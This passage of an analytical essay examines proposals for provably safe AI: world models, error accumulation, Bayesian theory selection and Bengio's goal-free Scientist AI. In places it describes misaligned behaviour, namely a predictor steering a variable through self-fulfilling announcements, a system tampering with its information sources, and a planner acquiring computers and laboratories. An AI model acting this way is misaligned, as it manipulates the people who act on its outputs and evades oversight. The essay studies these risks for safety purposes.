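At level 5, one might prove that a sorting program always puts its output in order, whatever happens outside the computer. The proof still assumes that the computer works. The processor model behind the xv6 proofs, for instance, contained a mistake.

Level 4 justifies a world model by deriving it from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues think the best current physical theories are completely accurate in some domains, since quantum gravity, for instance, seems irrelevant to today's AI systems. Deriving a car's behaviour directly from its atoms would take too much calculation, so the derivation would have to go through many intermediate models, with a proof linking each one to the next. One system can also combine levels, using a rigorous model of its sensors and a less rigorous one of the people around it.

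Some critics say the world is too complicated to model well enough to guarantee safety. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a safety guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong, while a plan needs a model only of the things it uses, and the planner can correct that model along the way. The accurate model might also exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form that people cannot audit.

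### How errors in a model add up

By the error estimate from Dalrymple and colleagues, a guarantee over $n$ steps holds with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$, where $\epsilon$ limits the chance that the model is wrong at any one step. With $\epsilon = 0.001$,

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90, \qquad 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37, \qquad 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.007.$$

For a 99 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, the error rate per step, $\epsilon$, has to be about one in 100,000. To show this by testing with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 300,000 steps without an error, under conditions that resemble actual use.

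The formula also assumes that the chance of an error stays below $\epsilon$ after any number of correct steps. Suppose a tide table has one wrong entry among 1,000 and nobody knows which. Each entry is wrong with probability 0.001, but a boat that uses all of them is certain to use the wrong one. By contrast, if the model fails only in a rare kind of storm that affects one voyage in a thousand from start to finish, the guarantee holds on 99.9 per cent of voyages. So the engineers need to know how the errors cluster as well as how common they are, which requires some understanding of why the model fails.

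### What the specification leaves open

A modeller has to choose the variables, the level of detail, the conditions under which the model applies, and how to represent people. If the safety specification settled all these choices, building a world model would be much like proving a given theorem.

The boat's specification mentions only its distance from the middle, so the model must include that variable. The specification doesn't list the things that can change the distance, such as wind, currents, barges and a jammed rudder, but engineers know most of these from long experience. For the system that screens DNA orders, the corresponding list would contain the sequence features that can make a molecule dangerous, and finding them is biological research.

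The specification does more to determine how detailed the model should be. Dalrymple and colleagues say the right level of detail depends on the specification and on how people will use the system. A coarser model makes proofs easier but may predict less accurately. Given a detailed model, a machine can search for a workable level of detail without changing its goal. It can start with a few large zones, see where the proof fails and split those zones until the proof succeeds.

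Every model also has limits. The steering equation might hold only below a certain speed, or only when there is no ice. Engineers can add those limits to the specification, so that the prover must also show that the boat always stays within them. But they first have to find these limits, and they can't learn from the model about conditions it doesn't represent.

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour would itself be a human-level AI. They suggest listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and proving that the system is safe in every case. Suppose a self-driving car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and must be able to stop before a pedestrian two metres from its path could step in front of it. If pedestrians move at up to 2 metres per second, the car has one second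 to stop and can travel at 6 metres per second, or about 22 kilometres per hour. If they can sprint at 8 metres per second, it has a quarter of a second and can travel at only about 5 kilometres per hour. The specification, "never hit a pedestrian", is the same in both cases, but someone has to decide how fast a pedestrian might plausibly run, and that decision determines whether the car is useful.

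### A common language for models

The modeller also needs a language for writing the model. The boat's steering requires a differential equation, its software switches between separate states such as "manual" and "automatic", and an engine failure is a random event. The modeller may know the greatest possible wind speed but not how likely each speed is. If the language could express uncertainty only as probabilities, the modeller would have to invent probabilities for the wind, and the final guarantee would depend on them.

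ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is looking for a common foundation for such languages. Ammann calls it a "meta-ontology" and explains that any single existing language would limit what people could model. The foundation should be able to represent systems with infinitely many states, combinations of random and predictable behaviour, and uncertainty both with and without known probabilities. The programme is betting on category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the relations between them, because circuits, graphs and many other modelling tools are diagrams of such objects and relations.

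Like the graph task, this is a search for good concepts, and no proof will show when it is finished. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of data that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which represents data as tables and became the basis of the database language SQL. Other ways to organise data were just as consistent, and people judged Codd's over many years by what they could build with it. ARIA also wants theorems about when models fit together, such as a theorem that two safe components remain safe when connected. A machine could prove those theorems, but only after someone has defined "component" and "connected".

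For models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, Ammann expects that verification may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. A checker could then confirm, for example, that two parts of a climate model assume the same amount of rainfall, but not that the amount is right. Checking consistency is still useful because large models have many authors.

### Inference over theories

Bayesian inference offers a way to turn model-building into a problem with a fixed target. Let $D$ be the data and $T$ a theory that might explain them. Then

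$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid T)\,P(T)}{\sum_{T'} P(D \mid T')\,P(T')}, \qquad P(T) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)},$$

where $\ell(T)$ is the length of the theory in bits. A theory gains weight if it made the data likely and loses half its weight for every extra bit it takes to write down. Once someone has fixed the data and the language, every theory has one correct probability, and a machine can try to calculate it. Instead of relying on a single model, engineers can then average over all of them and reject an action that is dangerous under any reasonably probable theory.

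However, the choice of language can decide the answer. Suppose engineers have watched the boat only within one metre of the middle. Theory $A$ is that the steering gets stronger in proportion to the boat's distance from the middle, however far out it is. Theory $B$ is that the steering stops getting stronger at one metre. Both fit the data perfectly. In a wind of 1.5 metres per second, the boat is safe under $A$, but under $B$ it can drift from one metre to the bank in two seconds.

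| | Length of $A$ | Length of $B$ | Probability of $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language with a short word for "in proportion to" | 20 bits | 26 bits | 1.5% |
| A language with a short word for "up to a limit" | 23 bits | 20 bits | 89% |

The lengths are invented to illustrate a real problem. More observations within one metre won't help, because the theories make the same predictions there. Data that distinguish the theories would eventually outweigh the effect of the language, because translating between two general-purpose languages adds at most a fixed length. However, we may have to make a safety decision before we have enough of that data.

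*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system built on this kind of inference and calls the choice of language an important open question. Mathematicians make the same kind of choice when they choose definitions. A new concept shortens some theories and so makes them more probable, even without new data.

Even with a fixed language, a machine may never find the best theory. The 2025 paper compares the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Without visiting every point, the searcher can't rule out a higher one. A machine can compare two given theories by multiplying each one's prior weight by the probability it gives the data, if it can calculate that probability. But no check shows that the search is over, as Lean's acceptance does for a proof. The paper suggests giving the machine all the theories that scientists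 have already proposed, so that it at least doesn't overlook those.

Limited computing power also affects the choice of concepts. The equations of quantum physics are short and accurate, but nobody can use them directly to predict what a large molecule will do. The paper predicts that a machine with limited resources would favour chemical theories for such molecules and biological ones for still larger systems. The machine's choice of concepts would therefore depend on which questions people asked and how much computing power they gave it.

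### Scientist AI

Bengio and his co-authors aim to build a machine that knows a great deal and has no goals, which they call Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The system keeps no memory between questions. It treats "someone wrote that the canal is three metres deep" as data, and "the canal is three metres deep" as a possible explanation of that data, whose probability it has to estimate.

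A machine that only makes accurate predictions could still steer events if people act on what it predicts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a number $z$ that goes up or down by 1 at each step. It goes up with whatever probability the machine announces, as long as that is between ¼ and ¾, so every announcement in this range is correct. The machine could steer $z$ to 10 by announcing ¾ whenever $z$ is below 10 and ¼ whenever it is above. Starting from zero, $z$ would get there in about 20 steps on average.

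Their remedy concerns training. They require "consequence-invariant" training, which never rewards the system, called the Predictor, for what happens after people use its predictions. In the example, up and down are mirror images, so a Predictor that respected this symmetry would have to satisfy

$$b(-z) = -b(z), \qquad \text{where } b(z) = P(\text{up} \mid z) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The machine that steers to 10 violates this because it pushes upwards at both 5 and $-5$. A machine that steers to 0 satisfies it, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry does not protect against such a machine. An untrained Predictor will almost certainly break the symmetry, so they require consequence-invariance only of the training process, not of the Predictor.

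Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \;\leq\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Suppose untrained Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share is one in a million and training can multiply it by at most 100, it can't exceed one in 10,000 after training.

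Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their illustration, a Predictor checks a chatbot's messages, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong judgements about each. If the mistakes were independent and each had a one in a hundred chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. But mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor that underestimated the harm done by flattery might make most of the 10,000 mistakes at once, and the chance of that could be closer to one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence, that neither factor can be computed directly in practice, and that honest mistakes caused by too little data are outside its scope. The theorem clarifies what someone would have to show, but it doesn't yet show that any actual system is safe. They also set out requirements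 for separating facts from claims in the data, but don't give a finished algorithm.

If all this works, the Predictor would estimate how probable a theory is, and a second component, the Explainer, would suggest theories and arguments for the Predictor to assess. LawZero's *Research*, a web page of the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, describes this as a generator "held accountable by a neutral estimator, allowing for creative thought". AlphaProof is similar in that it searches freely for candidates and a separate program checks them. But that program, Lean's kernel, is small and people can inspect it, whereas the Predictor is a neural network whose assessments are uncertain.

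One available check is whether its probabilities agree with each other. In the boat example, the chance of hitting the bank should equal

$$P(\text{hit}) = P(A)\,P(\text{hit} \mid A) + P(B)\,P(\text{hit} \mid B).$$

*Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that a predictor which violates this rule gives answers that depend on how someone divides the question. A predictor that passes the test can still be wrong. If it gave theory $B$ a probability of zero, it could be perfectly consistent and still send the boat into the bank.

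### Choosing experiments

The engineers could settle the matter by towing the boat 1.5 metres from the middle and seeing how strongly it steers back. A standard rule for choosing experiments is to prefer the one with the highest expected information gain,

$$\mathrm{EIG}(e) = H\big[P(T \mid D)\big] - \mathbb{E}_y\, H\big[P(T \mid D, e, y)\big],$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits and $y$ is the outcome of experiment $e$. The formula takes the present uncertainty about the theories and subtracts what is likely to remain afterwards.

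If theories $A$ and $B$ are equally probable, the uncertainty is one bit. Releasing the boat half a metre from the middle provides no information, because both theories predict the same result, but releasing it at 1.5 metres provides the full bit. If the instruments indicate the wrong theory one time in ten, the gain falls to about 0.53 bits.

Under the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI would suggest experiments in this way and people would carry them out. There are too many possible experiments to list, so a neural network would generate them, producing more informative ones more often. To train it, the system would sample an experiment, then a theory, then the result the theory predicts. From many such imaginary experiments, a second network would learn to estimate how informative a real one would be. Another copy of Scientist AI would check the suggestions for danger.

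Whether following the rule counts as goal selection depends on what the information is about. A botanist who identifies which of 1,024 equally likely species of weed grows in one part of the canal gains 10 bits. If the theories cover everything in the canal, the rule ranks this far above the steering test. The rule makes sense for engineers only if they measure the information gained about a particular question, such as whether the boat can reach the bank, in which case the weed survey scores zero. People therefore set the goal when they choose the question, and the rule finds ways to reach it. For world models in safety proofs, the specification provides a suitable question.

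However, if none of the theories under consideration mentions the wakes of barges, the rule can't give any experiment a high score for detecting them. An engineer who notices the boat rocking as a barge goes by may realise that the list of theories is incomplete. Somebody or something has to add a theory that includes wakes, and the need for one can't be discovered from the specification or the formula. Failed predictions can help by showing that something is wrong with every theory on the list, but they may come too late if the first failure is an accident.

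The rule also looks only one experiment ahead. A machine that planned to gain as much information as possible over several years would have the same reason as Minsky's machine to acquire computers, and laboratories as well. The 2025 paper warns that even a system for designing experiments might find ways to tamper with its sources of information, and suggests asking the system about a hypothetical world in which tampering is impossible.

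### Does discovery need agency?

Critics of Scientist AI doubt that a machine without goals could make discoveries. *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2025) argues that AI systems need better abstraction, better reasoning and closer contact with experiments, all working together, to make genuinely new discoveries. A scientist tries something, is surprised by the result, and changes both the theory and the next experiment. A machine that only answers questions seems unable to take part in this process.

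Bengio and colleagues consider a similar objection, that competitive AI systems must run experiments, gather information and adapt as they go. They answer that the whole system can do these things without giving the Predictor any goals. People, or ordinary program code that people can audit, would decide what to do next. The Predictor would receive the results as information, and its training would never reward it for the effects of its suggestions. But they concede that training the Predictor on the results of its own interventions would bring back the danger, and they leave the safety of agents built around the Predictor to future work.

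In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter claims that a machine is an agent if people plan to carry out the experiments it suggests. Another replies that agency depends on how people trained the machine. On this view, an agent's outputs are dangerous because training selected them to bring about an outcome, so the agent will adjust them to whatever its users are going to do. An ideal oracle gives its best estimate of the true answer, regardless of what anyone does with it. This reply seems right about a single factual question, but it is less convincing in a case a third commenter raises, where someone asks what program would make a robot achieve a goal and then installs the answer. Even if the question is factual, a true answer to it is a plan for achieving that goal.

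The criticism also applies to research that needs no laboratory. Inventing a theory takes a long series of decisions about what to think about next, which analogy to pursue and when to give up. A system that makes those decisions well seems to be pursuing a goal, even if it never acts on the outside world. Frey, for example, did not get the idea of turning a solution to Fermat's equation into an elliptic curve by estimating the probability of a statement someone had already written down.

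This criticism is persuasive about the Explainer, or whatever produces the theories. But a prover like AlphaProof also plans persistently, and its actions affect only formulas. Bengio and colleagues likewise want better predictions to be the only goal of any learned component that chooses tools. A search for theories could therefore involve much planning without aiming at anything outside the computer. Such a search is harder to confine than AlphaProof's, because the theories are about people, computers and laboratories, and a machine that understands these has much of the knowledge it would need to influence them.

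Some discoveries need less planning than this. The 2025 paper gives the example of AI systems that predict how proteins fold, which contributed a great deal to biology without acting as agents. But people had already decided that protein structures mattered and had spent decades measuring them. The example shows that a machine can find an accurate model once people have chosen the variables and collected the data, but it is weak evidence about a field where nobody yet knows what to measure.

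Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggests that if agency helps with discovery, a system trained to avoid it may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra power may itself make unintended agency more likely. The commenter thinks it might take experiments to find out which effect is larger. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes the more pessimistic argument that the system would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agents do.

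The separation also slows learning. Under the 2026 design, people can give the Predictor new results as background to a question, but it can learn permanently from the effects of its own predictions only in a later training run with a larger dataset. The robot scientist Adam, by contrast, used the results of its own experiments to revise its hypotheses. Developers competing to make discoveries will be tempted to build systems more like Adam, but controlled by far more capable models.
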